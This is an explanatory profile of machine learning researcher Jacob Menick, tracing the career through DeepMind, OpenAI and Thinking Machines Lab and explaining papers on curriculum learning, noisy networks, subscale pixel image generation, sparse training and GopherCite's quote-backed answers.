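# Jacob Menick: career and research at DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab

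## Who is Jacob Menick, and how did the career begin?

Jacob Menick is a machine learning researcher who has worked at DeepMind in London, at OpenAI, and at Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up of OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati. At DeepMind Menick worked on image generation, sparse neural networks and language models, and was one of three equal first authors of GopherCite (2022), a language model that backs its answers with quotes. OpenAI's own credits name Menick as a pretraining lead for GPT-4o and a lead of GPT-4o mini. In outline, the career runs:

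- to 2015: a bachelor's degree in mathematics at Reed College in Oregon
- September 2015 to May 2022: research engineer at DeepMind
- from about 2018: doctoral study at University College London (UCL), alongside the DeepMind post
- September 2022 to February 2025: OpenAI
- from February 2025: member of technical staff at Thinking Machines Lab

The months in this list all come from The Org's *Jacob Menick*, a profile on a site that hosts company organisation charts, as it stood in December 2025. The profile cites no sources. Menick's papers carry a DeepMind affiliation from April 2017 to March 2022, which confirms those years, but the exact start and end dates come only from the profile. The last move has some circumstantial support. Goldman (2025), in *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati finally unveils her Thinking Machines Lab startup*, reported on 18 February 2025 that the lab had announced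 29 employees, at least seven of them from OpenAI. The article does not name Menick, but its date is consistent with the move.

It is less certain whether Menick is still at Thinking Machines Lab. Fortune (2026) reported in January 2026 a wave of departures from the lab, including three members of its founding team. The Org places Menick on that team, but the three people Fortune named were others. The lab's website names no staff.

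Other profiles are less accurate. Mesh's *Jacob Menick*, a page generated by a contact-management app, agrees with the list above on Reed, UCL and the DeepMind start, but still has Menick working at DeepMind. It also credits Menick with a weather-forecasting model that is not in dblp's *Jacob Menick*, an entry in a standard computer science bibliography. LLMpeople's *Jacob Menick*, in an automated directory of AI researchers, describes Menick as a former doctoral student at Harvard. That is almost certainly a mistake. The title page of the GopherCite paper, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), lists Menick's affiliations as DeepMind and UCL's computer science department.

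There is no sign that Menick finished the UCL doctorate. The Org still described it as under way in December 2025, about seven years after the start date that Mesh gives. The dblp bibliography lists no thesis, but this is weak evidence because such bibliographies miss many theses. The thesis title is also unknown, and the only subject given is "Artificial Intelligence".

### Some terms

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, engineers feed it examples, measure its error with a number called the loss, and nudge every weight in the direction that lowers the loss.

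An autoregressive model generates data one piece at a time and predicts each piece from those before it. In text the pieces are words or fragments of words; in a picture they can be pixels. The approach rests on an identity of probability theory, which for a sequence of three pieces reads:

P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

A network that can estimate the next piece can produce a whole page by doing so repeatedly. Its loss on each piece is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to what actually came next, so the lower that probability, the higher the loss.

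Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. A pretrained model continues text fluently and has absorbed many facts, but it is an awkward assistant because the most likely text to follow a question on a web page may be another question. Post-training covers the later stages that shape this behaviour. Engineers usually start by training the model to imitate examples of good answers, then use people's judgements of its answers.

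That further step is reinforcement learning from human preferences. Raters look at two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such comparisons to give any answer a single score r. In the usual formulation the difference in scores fixes the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

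Equal scores mean even odds, and a two-point lead means about 88%. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model's weights towards answers that score well. Training uses a reward model because it needs far more judgements than people could supply. The reward model also inherits people's blind spots, so an answer that merely looks right to a rater scores as well as one that is right.

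### What a credit can show

Most public knowledge of Menick's work comes from lists of contributors. By convention in machine learning, the first author of a paper did the largest share of the hands-on work, an asterisk marks people who shared that place, and the last author is often the senior one. It is hard to tell what someone in the middle did. For example, dblp lists Menick as thirteenth of 80 authors on the 2021 paper about Gopher, DeepMind's large language model, which doesn't show what Menick contributed. Menick's first place on a two-author paper about image generation in 2018 is much better evidence.

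dblp lists nine conference papers for Menick, while ML Anthology lists eight, omitting one from 2021.

Patents are a useful check on authorship credits because American law limits inventorship to people who helped conceive at least one of the claims. That is a stricter test than authorship customs, although companies may apply it loosely. Trea's list of patents under Menick's full name, *Jacob Lee Menick*, includes DeepMind patents that match both 2017 papers described below.

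A March 2026 copy of Menick's dblp record lists nothing newer than 2022, and the best documents for the OpenAI period are the contributor lists the company compiled about its own staff. Such a list can show that OpenAI regarded someone as a lead on a named part of a project, but not which ideas or decisions were that person's, how large the team was, or how several leads divided the work.

### Choosing the next lesson

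Menick's first listed publication, *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (Graves, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017), is about the order in which to train a network on different tasks. Menick was the third of five authors, and they presented the work at ICML, one of the field's main conferences. The idea that networks might learn faster by starting with easy tasks was already more than twenty years old. In practice, engineers had to decide by hand when to move on to harder tasks, typically by setting a score that the network had to reach. This requires someone to rank the tasks by difficulty, which is often impossible.

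Graves and colleagues replaced the hand-made rule with a bandit algorithm. The name comes from a gambler at a row of slot machines, who sees only the payoff of the machine just played and must balance trying new machines against returning to good ones. Here each task is a machine, and the payoff is how much the network learned from it.

1. The algorithm draws a task at random, with probabilities that depend on a running weight w for each of the N tasks: π(k) = (1 − ε) · e^wₖ / Σᵢ e^wᵢ + ε/N. With ε at 0.05, one draw in twenty ignores the weights, so no task drops out for good.
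2. The network trains on a batch of examples from that task.
3. A progress signal measures what the network gained. The simplest, prediction gain, is the loss on the batch before the training step minus the loss on the same batch after it.
4. The algorithm divides the gain by the time the batch took and rescales it to lie between −1 and 1, using the 20th and 80th percentiles of past gains as the limits.
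5. The algorithm updates the weights. It divides the payoff by the probability of having picked that task, which stops rarely chosen tasks from being undervalued, and it lets old evidence fade, because a task that taught the network a lot yesterday may have nothing left to teach today.

The method depends on step 3. Prediction gain takes little compute to calculate, but it is biased. To a first approximation, its average equals true progress plus a term that grows with the variance of the gradients, so the algorithm will favour the noisier of two equally instructive tasks. Measuring the improvement on a fresh batch from the same task removes the bias but gives a more erratic signal. The paper also tries signals that reward an increase in the amount of information the weights store. The reasoning is that a network should become more complex only where this helps it compress the data, and hence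 generalise.

The tests used LSTMs, a standard type of network for sequences before today's language models, with ten runs per setting. One test checked the signals themselves by letting the network choose among texts generated by eleven statistical models of the King James Bible, ranging from pure letter frequencies to models that looked ten characters back. Most of the complexity signals quickly steered the network to the most structured text, and the signals based on loss steered it toward that text more slowly. Training directly on the most structured text works best, so no curriculum was needed in this test.

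In a harder test, the network had to read a string of random bits and reproduce it a set number of times. String lengths and repeat counts each ranged from 1 to 13, giving 169 tasks, and the target was the hardest combination. Training on the target alone failed completely. When the best complexity signal guided the choice of tasks, the network learned the target about twice as fast as when tasks were drawn uniformly at random. It first practised short strings with many repeats, then long strings with few. Compared with uniform drawing, prediction gain was somewhat faster and three other signals were much worse.

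On bAbI, a set of 20 artificial question-answering tasks, the network learned faster with prediction gain than with uniform drawing, and got under 5% of questions wrong on more of the tasks. With the complexity signal that had done so well on copying, it learned faster than with uniform drawing at first but ended slightly behind.

The headline result, a halving of training time, came from one signal on one problem. Graves and colleagues acknowledge this and call uniform sampling "a surprisingly strong benchmark". They guess that the tasks on which a network is improving fastest dominate its updates anyway, which gives it a rough curriculum even when tasks are sampled uniformly. They also had no hand-designed curriculum to compare against. *An Empirical Comparison of Syllabuses for Curriculum Learning* (2018) later made that comparison and found that the best ordering depends on the task,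 but that prediction gain was very competitive with every hand-made ordering it tried. The method therefore seems to spare engineers some tuning without reliably beating a good choice made by hand.

### Exploring with noisy weights

*Noisy Networks for Exploration* (Fortunato, Azar and colleagues, 2017) appeared two months after the curriculum paper. It is about reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting and collecting rewards. It lists Menick fourth of thirteen authors, directly after three joint first authors. Menick was also fourth on the original preprint, which had twelve authors. The joint first authorship implies that others did the main work, so this paper is weaker evidence of Menick's own contribution than the curriculum paper, which lists Menick third of five.

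An agent that always takes the action it currently rates highest may never discover a better one. In 2017, the common remedy was to have the agent act at random a small fraction of the time. Another was to add a bonus to the training objective for keeping its choice of action unpredictable. Both methods make individual actions more random, but this seldom produces the sustained change of behaviour that may be needed to find a distant reward. Researchers also have to choose how much randomness to use.

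Fortunato and colleagues put the randomness into the network's weights instead. An ordinary layer computes y = wx + b, where x is the input, w the weights and b a constant offset. The noisy version computes

y = (μʷ + σʷ ⊙ εʷ) x + μᵇ + σᵇ ⊙ εᵇ

Each weight now has a central value μ and a noise level σ. The ε terms are fresh random numbers with an average of zero, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Training adjusts both μ and σ, so the agent can learn how randomly to act in different situations without a preset schedule. To save computation, the two simpler agents in the tests drew one random number per input and one per output, then multiplied them in pairs. A layer with 500 inputs and 500 outputs then needs 1,000 random numbers instead of 250,500.

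The researchers added noisy layers to three existing agents, DQN, Dueling and A3C, and removed the agents' original exploration rules. DQN estimates the future reward of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. Dueling refines DQN by estimating the value of the situation separately from the advantage of each action. A3C directly learns a policy for choosing actions. The researchers tested the agents on 57 Atari video games, with three runs per game, and scored them on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a human player's performance.

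| Agent | Median score, original | Median score, noisy | Mean score, original | Mean score, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 83 | 123 | 319 | 379 |
| Dueling | 132 | 172 | 524 | 633 |
| A3C | 80 | 94 | 293 | 347 |

The median is a better guide than the mean, which a few games with very high scores pull up. The medians rose by 48%, 30% and 18% relative to the original agents. The paper's text mistakenly calls the largest and smallest of these gains "percentage points", but on the human scale they were 40 and 14 points. All three agents improved on most of the games, and the change raised DQN's median from below human level to above it.

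The reason it worked is less clear. The argument for noisy weights was that one random change to the network can alter behaviour consistently over many steps. A3C holds its noise fixed for a stretch of play, yet DQN and Dueling, which draw new noise before every action, gained more. Perhaps it matters more that the noise depends on the situation and that its level is learned, or perhaps noisy weights simply help the network to train. Fortunato and colleagues raise this last possibility and say that separating the two effects needs further analysis. They tracked the noise during training on five games, expecting that the agent might learn to switch it off. The noise shrank in the last layer in all five games, but grew in the layer before that in three.

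## What did Menick contribute to image generation and sparse networks?

Menick's main work on images is the Subscale Pixel Network, a method for generating large pictures pixel by pixel. Menick and Nal Kalchbrenner of Google Brain introduced it in *Generating High Fidelity Images with Subscale Pixel Networks and Multidimensional Upscaling* (2018), which marks their contributions as equal. ML Anthology lists the paper at ICLR 2019, a leading conference on neural networks. The method orders pixels by extending a scheme that Kalchbrenner and others had used for audio earlier in 2018. In the acknowledgements, Menick and Kalchbrenner credit Andriy Mnih with "formative ideas" about generating colours in stages.

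### Why large images are hard

An autoregressive image model usually starts at the top left and goes along each row, predicting the red, green and blue values of each pixel in turn. A 256 by 256 image has 65,536 pixels and therefore 196,608 values.

One difficulty is memory. To keep a picture consistent, a model has to take account of pixels near the top when it predicts those near the bottom. Models usually do this with self-attention, which compares every position with every other, so the memory it needs grows with the square of the number of positions. A 32×32-pixel image requires about a million comparisons, and a 256×256 image requires over four billion. Menick and Kalchbrenner describe this requirement as severely limiting beyond 32×32. Earlier models avoided the problem by attending only to nearby pixels or by training on crops, but they captured the picture's overall layout less well.

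The other difficulty is that the training loss counts every colour value equally, though much of the information in a photograph is grain and slight changes of shade that a viewer hardly notices. A network of limited size can lower its loss by modelling these details well and still generate a dog with the wrong number of legs.

### Cutting the image into slices

The Subscale Pixel Network deals with the memory problem by changing the order of the pixels. Take a 4×4 image with its pixels numbered in reading order:

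```
 1   2   3   4
 5   6   7   8
 9  10  11  12
13  14  15  16
```

With a scaling factor S of 2, each slice takes every second pixel in both directions:

- slice A: 1, 3, 9, 11
- slice B: 2, 4, 10, 12
- slice C: 5, 7, 13, 15
- slice D: 6, 8, 14, 16

Each slice is a coarse 2×2 version of the whole picture. The network generates A, then B given A, then C given A and B, and finally D given the other three:

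P(image) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A, B) × P(D | A, B, C)

Within each slice, the model still generates pixels one at a time in reading order. Autoregressive models rely on the chain rule of probability, which holds for any fixed order, so generating the pixels in this order involves no approximation.

The order changes which predictions are easy. In ordinary reading order, the model predicts pixel 6 from pixels 1 to 5, which include only four of its eight neighbours. In the sliced order, pixel 6 comes first in slice D, after the model has generated all eight neighbours, so it mostly has to fill a gap. Slice A is harder than in reading order, because the model has to predict pixel 3 from pixel 1 without pixel 2.

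For real images, Menick and Kalchbrenner chose S so that every slice measured 32×32. A 128×128 image gives 16 slices and a 256×256 image gives 64. One network takes a stack of the finished slices, with blank slices in place of those not yet generated, and condenses it into a single 32×32 summary. A second network, the decoder, uses that summary to generate the next slice. Because both networks handle only 32×32 grids, memory use stays nearly constant as the image grows, and is up to 64 times lower for a 256×256 image. Training also takes less computation, because each step uses only one randomly chosen slice per image.

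Slicing does not reduce the number of predictions. To draw one 256×256 picture, the network still has to produce 196,608 values one after another.

### Coarse colours before fine ones

The paper's remedy for the second difficulty is depth upscaling. A standard image stores each colour value as eight bits, giving 256 levels. For example, the value 173 is 10101101 in binary. The first three bits, 101, place it between 160 and 191, and the other five give its exact position in that range.

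One network generates the first three bits of every colour value, which yields a complete image with eight levels per colour. A second network then generates the remaining five bits, using the coarse image as a guide, so the first can use all its capacity for shapes and layout. A third, separate network can optionally generate the initial 32×32 slice. With all three networks, the system for 128×128 images had about 650 million weights.

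### Scores in bits per dimension

Menick and Kalchbrenner scored their models in bits per dimension, where a dimension is one colour value. The measure is the loss on images kept out of training, with logarithms to base 2, averaged over all the values:

bits per dimension = −log₂ P(image) / (height × width × 3)

Lower scores are better. A model that gave equal probability to all 256 levels would score 8. A score of 3.08 means that the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to the correct values was about 12%. A model with that score could in principle compress a 128×128 image without loss from 49 kilobytes to about 19.

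The tests used ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, and CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity faces. The last two rows below use images reduced to five bits per value, so their scores cannot be compared with the others.

| Images | Best earlier score in the paper | Decoder without slicing | With slicing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet 32×32 | 3.77 (Image Transformer) | 3.79 | 3.85 |
| ImageNet 64×64 | 3.57 (Gated PixelCNN) | 3.52 | 3.53 |
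| ImageNet 128×128 | 3.55 (Parallel Multiscale) | – | 3.08 |
| ImageNet 256×256 | none | – | 2.97 |
| ImageNet 64×64, 5-bit | 1.76 (Glow) | – | 1.41 |
| CelebA-HQ 256×256, 5-bit | 1.03 (Glow) | – | 0.61 |

Slicing didn't help on small images. It made the score worse at 32×32, and worse still (3.91) with 8×8 slices, probably because such slices are too coarse to show much. The record at 64×64 came from using the decoder alone. The evidence for slicing comes from larger images, including a large margin of 0.47 at 128×128. The only earlier model with a score at that size, Parallel Multiscale, gives up some accuracy for speed by generating many pixels at once, and it was already 0.13 behind Gated PixelCNN at 64×64. That probably accounts for part of the 0.47 gap, though I doubt it accounts for most of it.

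The measure also has little to do with what people see. At 128×128, the total of 3.08 splits into 0.46 for the three coarse bits and 2.62 for the five fine ones, so about 85% of the loss comes from fine shading. Generating coarse colours first left the score unchanged at 128×128 and made it slightly worse at 256×256 (3.01 against 2.97), but Menick and Kalchbrenner found the pictures much more coherent. They judged this by eye and included samples in the paper, but gave no numerical measure of picture quality. They also described the faces their model generated as similar in fidelity to those from generative adversarial networks (GANs), then the leading method, which train a generator against a second network trained to tell its pictures from real ones.

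### Predicting a compressed image instead

In his next paper on images, Menick stopped working with raw pixels. Nash, Menick and colleagues (2021) stated in *Generating images with sparse representations* that, to their knowledge, no model of this family working on raw pixels had reached competitive quality on ImageNet at 256×256 or above. That claim covers the Subscale Pixel Network. Menick was second of four authors, all at DeepMind, and they presented the work at ICML 2021.

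Their model, DCTransformer, generates the kind of data found inside a JPEG file:

1. The method separates brightness from colour, halves the resolution of the colour, and cuts the image into blocks, typically of 8×8 pixels.
2. The discrete cosine transform rewrites the 64 numbers in a block as amounts of 64 wave patterns, from completely flat to very fine. These amounts are called coefficients.
3. The method divides each coefficient by a set number and rounds the result. The divisors are larger for fine patterns, to which the eye is less sensitive. At a medium quality setting, a brightness coefficient of 48 becomes 3 if it belongs to the flat pattern and 0 if it belongs to the finest.
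4. It discards the zeros and lists everything else as triples: which pattern, which block, what value.

A block of plain sky may need only one triple, where a pixel model needs 64 predictions for each colour. A block of fur needs many triples. The list is ordered from flat patterns to fine ones, so the image starts blurred and sharpens as more triples are generated. For each triple, the network predicts the pattern, then the place, then the value. Its predictions therefore determine where detail is added as well as what is added, whereas a pixel model must generate every location in a fixed order.

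Like the Subscale Pixel Network, DCTransformer generates the broad picture before the detail. Both methods also train on one piece at a time and use a separate network to condense what came before. DCTransformer needed this because its lists could still exceed 100,000 triples for the largest images, and it trained on 896 at a time. The main difference is that the Subscale Pixel Network eventually has to model the fine shading, while DCTransformer discards much of the fine detail before training begins.

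Because of that loss, bits per dimension no longer allow a fair comparison between models. Nash and colleagues used three other measures. Precision is the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real images that resemble generated ones. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the overall statistics of the two sets of images, and a lower score is better.

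| Images | Model | Precision | Recall | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | BigGAN-deep (a GAN) | 0.78 | 0.35 | 6.59 |
| ImageNet | VQ-VAE-2 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 31.11 |
| ImageNet | DCTransformer | 0.36 | 0.67 | 36.51 |
| Bedrooms | StyleGAN (a GAN) | 0.55 | 0.48 | 2.45 |
| Bedrooms | DCTransformer | 0.44 | 0.56 | 6.40 |

The most similar model is VQ-VAE-2, which also generates a compressed image autoregressively but needs a neural network to learn the compression first. DCTransformer had the best recall on four of the five datasets, so it covered more of the variety in real photographs. It also scored best on three of the five by a version of FID that is more sensitive to layout. On the standard FID it was best only on pictures of towers, where no StyleGAN samples were available for comparison. The abstract's description of the scores as "competitive with state of the art methods" is fair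 for bedrooms and generous for ImageNet. Nash and colleagues call the results mixed. They report that the samples had realistic textures but were less reliably coherent than those of GANs, and that good results on complex images took much more computation.

The same network could colour black-and-white photographs or enlarge small ones, since both tasks amount to completing a list whose beginning is given. It generated images of leaves measuring 2,048 pixels on the long side, which Nash and colleagues believed were the first good results from a neural network at that size without guiding input.

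Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps, have since largely replaced autoregressive models for generating images, according to Tekalp's *Image Modeling* (2026). Autoregressive generation is still used in systems that handle text and pictures together, but there it mostly predicts learned codes for parts of an image rather than pixels. *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) forecasts that pixel-by-pixel modelling will become feasible within five years, and identifies computing power as the main obstacle.

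### Rewiring a sparse network during training

In these image papers, the data is sparse. Menick also worked on sparse networks, which lack most of the possible connections. The standard way to make one is pruning, in which engineers train a full network and gradually remove its weakest connections. Pruning saves memory and computation when the network is in use, but the full network still has to fit in memory during training.

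In *Rigging the Lottery*, Evci, Gale and colleagues (2019) kept the network sparse throughout training. Menick was third of five authors, and the paper appeared at ICML 2020. Their method, RigL, starts from random connections. Every 100 training steps, it drops the weakest ones, at first 30% of the total, and adds the same number where, based on the gradient, they would reduce the loss fastest. New connections start at zero, so adding them does not change the network's output.

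The main test used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with 90% of its connections missing. It classified 65.8% of ImageNet pictures correctly with a fixed random pattern of connections, and 72.0% with RigL. Training five times as long raised the RigL figure to 75.7%, close to the full network's 76.8%. This took about half the full network's training computation. Pruning reached 73.9% with a similar amount of computation. On a text task, RigL beat the other methods that stay sparse throughout training but did worse than pruning. The savings are measured in arithmetic operations, and the hardware of the time could not fully turn them into faster training.

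### Learning from a sequence without storing it

Menick's other first-author paper from these years is about recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a fixed number of values, called the state, from each step to the next. *A Practical Sparse Approximation for Real Time Recurrent Learning* (Menick, Elsen and colleagues, 2020) again lists its first two authors as equal contributors. ICLR (2021) selected it for a spotlight talk under its final title, *Practical Real Time Recurrent Learning with a Sparse Approximation*.

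The usual training method, backpropagation through time, runs the network over a whole sequence, stores every state, and then works backwards to find how each weight affected the loss. Its memory use grows with the length of the sequence, and the weights cannot change until the sequence ends. Real-time recurrent learning works forwards instead. At every step it keeps a table J with the influence of each weight on each unit of the state, and updates it by the rule

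Jₜ = Iₜ + Dₜ Jₜ₋₁

Here I is the direct effect of the weights at this step, and D describes how each unit of the old state affects each unit of the new one. The method needs no history, and the weights can change after every step. But J is large. A simple recurrent network with 100 units has 100 × 100 = 10,000 recurrent weights, so J holds 100 × 10,000 = 1,000,000 influences. Updating them takes about 100 million multiplications per step, compared with about 10,000 to run the recurrent part of the network.

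The paper's method, SnAp (for sparse n-step approximation), keeps an influence only if the weight can reach the unit within n steps. In a simple network each weight feeds directly into one unit, so SnAp-1 keeps one influence per weight, or 10,000 in the example. It follows the effect of a weight on that unit through time, but ignores any effect that travels through other units. SnAp-2 adds the units reachable in one further step. In a fully connected network this is all of them, which brings back the complete table. In a sparse network it is only a few, and this is where the method joins up with Menick's other work. For the same 100 units, the approximate number of stored influences is:

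| Method | All connections present | 90% of connections absent |
|---|---|---|
| Exact real-time learning | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| SnAp-2 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| SnAp-1 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

Sparse recurrent networks are useful because they can predict text better than full networks with the same number of weights. In a separate experiment with ordinary training and pruning, Menick and colleagues held the number of weights constant while increasing the number of units. A network with 4,096 units and 99.9% of its connections absent predicted Wikipedia text better than a full network with 128 units, at 1.38 bits per character compared with 1.55. It also slightly outperformed a full network with over six times as many weights.

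The first test of SnAp was to predict Wikipedia text character by character, with weight updates only at the end of each 128-character sequence. This setting favours backpropagation, which computes the exact gradient. SnAp-1 clearly beat two other approximations with similar computing requirements. One of them, UORO, did worse than leaving the recurrent weights at their random starting values. With 75% of the connections missing, SnAp-1 and SnAp-2 both performed close to backpropagation.

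In the second test, the network had to repeat a string of bits, which became one bit longer whenever the network's error fell below a set threshold. Menick's 2017 paper had tried to replace this kind of hand-made curriculum. The weights in this test could change after every step. Backpropagation limited to a single step failed completely to learn long strings. SnAp-2 and SnAp-3 mostly matched or beat full backpropagation on the two more elaborate types of recurrent network, LSTM and GRU, but not on the simple type.

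That result measures learning against the amount of data read, not the amount of computation used. SnAp-1 needs about as much computation as backpropagation, or twice as much for an LSTM. SnAp-2 needed about 45 times as much for a GRU with 512 units and 98.4% of its connections absent, and about 600 times as much for one with 128 units and 75% absent. SnAp-1, the version that needs little enough computation for general use, did not produce the strongest results. The approximation may also get worse with training. In a network of eight units, SnAp-2 kept 97% of the total influence after 100 training steps but only 51% after 100,000.

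SnAp-2 is practical only in very sparse networks, where the choice of connections matters a great deal, as RigL had shown. But RigL occasionally needs gradients for all possible connections, including absent ones, and SnAp saves memory by not computing these. Menick, Evci and Elsen had worked on both methods but could not combine them, and the SnAp experiments used fixed random connections. The SnAp paper lists this incompatibility and poor hardware and software support for sparse computation as obstacles to larger networks. *Massive Redundancy in Gradient Transport Enables Sparse Online Learning* (2026) describes SnAp as "the closest prior work" to its own method of thinning out the influences that a recurrent network carries forward.

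## How did GopherCite back its answers with quotes, and how well did it work?

Menick moved into language models with Gopher, which has 280 billion weights. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) lists Menick as a contributor to model parallelism (splitting one network across many chips), saving the model's state during training, the shared code library, fine-tuning, and tests of how well Gopher answered questions from memory. The network had to be split because training it took about 160 times the memory of a single chip core. Menick also co-authored papers on two related systems, though neither marks Menick as a main contributor. RETRO, described in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021), looks up passages similar to the text it is continuing. With this help, it performed comparably to GPT-3, OpenAI's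 2020 model, with 25 times fewer weights. *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) joined a language model to an image model, so that a user could show it a few captioned pictures and then ask about a new one.

Menick's part in GopherCite was much larger. The paper lists Menick, Maja Trebacz and Vladimir Mikulik as equal contributors. Its statement of contributions names Menick first among those who designed the training scheme, designed the evaluations and wrote the text. It also calls Menick "accountable for its outcome", under the supervision of Nat McAleese and Geoffrey Irving. Menick and colleagues credit Mikulik and McAleese with proposing the central idea of putting the evidence inside the answer. Menick and Mikulik developed the software that keeps the quotes exact, starting from a prototype by Irving.

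### From a question to a quote

DeepMind built GopherCite in response to hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models produce. *GopherCite*, the announcement on DeepMind's website (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), gives the example of a question about how many times Lake Placid had hosted the Winter Olympics. Gopher replied with 1932, 1936 and 1980, but Lake Placid did not host the Games in 1936. GopherCite answered "two" and showed a Wikipedia passage with the years 1932 and 1980.

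GopherCite first sends the question, unchanged, to Google Search. It takes up to ten of the resulting pages and reduces them to plain text. Many pages are too long for the model, so the system keeps only the text around the snippet that Google displayed, up to a total of 4,096 tokens (a little under 3,000 words). It does not check whether a page is reliable.

The model then writes the answer, the title of the page and the quote as one string, with special markers between the parts. By the same rule of probability that Menick's image models used:

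P(answer, quote | question, pages) = P(answer | question, pages) × P(quote | answer, question, pages)

The model gives its answer first and then picks a quote to fit it. The paper acknowledges that nothing in the method ensures that the quoted passage is the reason for the answer. In *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety, pressed Irving on the worry that training rewards the model for making up convincing evidence after the fact. Irving replied that the model has at least read the page before it answers, and that tracing the true origin of an answer is a job for research on the inner workings of networks. The reply is fair but incomplete, since a model could still answer from memory and then look for a sentence that matches. The origin of the answer matters little, though, to a reader who only wants to check it.

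The quotes are exact because the software restricts what the model can write. GopherCite can use any token in its answer, but once it opens a quote, the software rules out every token that would depart from the text of the pages. Suppose a page contains the words "in 1932 and 1980". After "in 1932 and", the model can continue with "1980", close the quote, or start a new fragment from elsewhere in the text, but it cannot write a "1936" that the text does not contain. A quote can still distort the source somewhat because it can join separate fragments. Since the answer itself is not restricted, "verified" in the paper's title means only that the quoted words are in the source, not that the answer is true.

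### Training on people's judgements

No good collection of answers with quotes existed to train on, so the researchers showed Gopher a few examples and had it generate tens of thousands of candidates, which paid raters then judged. An answer counted as plausible if it would be a reasonable, on-topic reply in a conversation, and as supported if the quote was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. Raters also said which of two answers they preferred, and for these comparisons they had instructions to assume that Wikipedia is always correct. They could not look anything up.

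In the first round of screening raters, 100 people rated 20 pairs of answers that the researchers had already rated. Only 24 met the 85% threshold for agreement with the researchers and stayed in the pool. Three more rounds brought the pool to 113.

In the supervised stage, the researchers trained Gopher for only 60 steps on about 5,000 answers that raters had found both plausible and supported. They stopped there to preserve the variety of the original model's output. Even so, the model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time without the software's restriction.

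The researchers then trained the reward model, a smaller network of seven billion weights, on 33,242 comparisons. About one in six came from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset whose claims the researchers turned into questions and answers. Some of these comparisons paired a claim accompanied by real evidence with the same claim accompanied by random sentences. The reward model receives the question, the answer and the quote, as the raters did, but not the rest of the page, so it cannot detect when a quote is misleading out of context.

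To answer a question, GopherCite writes many candidates, typically 16 or 64, working through the search results in turn, and shows the one with the highest score from the reward model. Reinforcement learning uses the same scores to train the model to answer well on the first attempt, with separate penalties for drifting too far from the supervised model and for faulty quotes. If the chosen answer scores below a set threshold, the system can reply "I don't know" instead. The researchers ran the full cycle of rating and training four times for short factual questions, and twice more for questions that need an explanation.

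### How often the quotes supported the answers

Menick and colleagues tested the system on NaturalQuestions, which contains factual questions people typed into Google, and on ELI5, which contains requests for explanations from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The scores below are the percentages of answers that raters, by majority vote, found both plausible and supported. They cover 115 questions from NaturalQuestions and 121 from ELI5.

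| System | NaturalQuestions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer with a paragraph chosen by people | 83.5 | – |
| FiD-DPR, an earlier question-answering system | 58.3 | – |
| Gopher with example answers only, best-matching passage added | – | 42.1 |
| GopherCite, supervised training, first answer | 50.4 | 36.4 |
| GopherCite, reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9 | 46.3 |
| GopherCite, supervised training, best of 64 | 80.0 | 57.9 |
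| GopherCite, reinforcement learning, best of 64 (NaturalQuestions) or 16 (ELI5) | 74.8 | 66.9 |

With so few questions, the 90% confidence intervals extend about six to eight points either way. The gap between GopherCite's 80% and the human 83.5% is well within that range. GopherCite's lead over FiD-DPR is larger than that, but FiD-DPR was not designed to show evidence, so the researchers had to attach one of the passages it had read.

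Most of the improvement came from choosing one of 64 candidate answers, which lifted the supervised model from 50.4% to 80.0% on NaturalQuestions. This takes a lot of computation, because a network of 280 billion weights has to write all 64 answers to each question. Reinforcement learning added about ten points to the score for the first answer on both NaturalQuestions and ELI5. Combined with a choice among candidates, it helped on ELI5 but seemed to do slightly worse than supervised training on NaturalQuestions. Menick and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning made the candidates more alike, which left less to gain from choosing among them. They also note that it used four ELI5 questions for every one from NaturalQuestions.

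A check showed that the raters paid attention to the evidence. When the researchers gave them correct answers from NaturalQuestions paired with a random sentence from the right Wikipedia article, the score fell from 83.5% to 3.5%.

The headline figures may be somewhat generous. The ELI5 questions were limited to those whose top Reddit answer included a link and was of moderate length, which the paper says probably made them better posed and easier to support. The researchers also chose 64 candidates for one set and 16 for the other after seeing which number worked best on those sets. The announcement says that GopherCite answered "correctly" about 80% and 67% of the time, but the raters judged whether answers were plausible and supported, not whether they were correct. Filan asked Irving how many of the answers that met the raters' criteria were actually correct. Irving thought that false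 ones were quite infrequent, but did not believe the team had computed a good estimate.

In a separate comparison, raters chose between GopherCite's answers and human ones. Counting ties as half, they preferred GopherCite's answers 49.5% of the time on NaturalQuestions and 42.9% of the time on ELI5, where the human answers were the top Reddit answers.

### The value of "I don't know"

The announcement calls GopherCite's ability to decline to answer a core contribution. When GopherCite answered only the 70% of questions whose answers the reward model scored highest, the share of good answers rose above 90% on NaturalQuestions and above 80% on ELI5. These scores were a better guide to which questions to skip than the probability the language model gave its own answer.

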